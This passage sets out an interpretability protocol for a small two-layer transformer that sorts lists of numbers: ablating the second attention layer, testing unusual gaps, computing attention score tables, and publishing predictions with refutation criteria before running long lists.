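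3. With the second attention layer still ablated, record how often the model chooses the right number when the gap is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
4. Restore the layer and test the model on shuffled runs of 16 consecutive numbers and on 16-number lists with a single gap of 60. The model should make no mistakes on either. If it does, the team narrows the range or stops.
5. Calculate how the first attention layer would divide its attention on long lists. Without position embeddings, its score for one token attending to another depends only on those two tokens. There are 256 numbers and a separator, so the weights determine a table of 257 × 257, or 66,049, scores. If the right number would get much less attention on long lists than on the runs of consecutive numbers, step 4 was too easy a test, and the team again narrows the range.
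6. Publish the predictions, then run 1,000 lists of each length.

Steps 2 to 4 use only lists of the training length. Step 4 checks whether the parts still work with unusual gaps, and step 5 checks whether the extra numbers in a long list would draw attention away from the right one. The second attention layer is harder to check in advance because its scores also depend on the first layer's output.

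Suppose the model turns out to be two-stage and passes every test. The team might publish these two predictions:

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The intact model chooses at least 99 percent of the numbers correctly at each length | Accuracy below 99 percent at any of the three lengths |
| With the second attention layer ablated, accuracy at each gap from 1 to 5 stays within 10 percentage points of its value in step 3 | A larger change at any of these gaps, at any of the three lengths |

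The prediction about the intact model is fairly safe, because every two-stage model that Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists of 16 or more numbers sorted long lists almost perfectly. Someone who knew only that and the result of step 2 would make the same prediction. The prediction about the ablated model is riskier, because it depends on the claim that gap size, not list length, determines what the first attention layer can do alone.

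If the intact model sorts the long lists but the ablated model's accuracy at a gap of 1 falls from 100 to 60 percent, the team predicted the behavior correctly but for the wrong reason. They might then discover that attention thins out in the first layer and that the second layer makes up for it. They would need to test this new explanation on a model they had not yet run on long lists.
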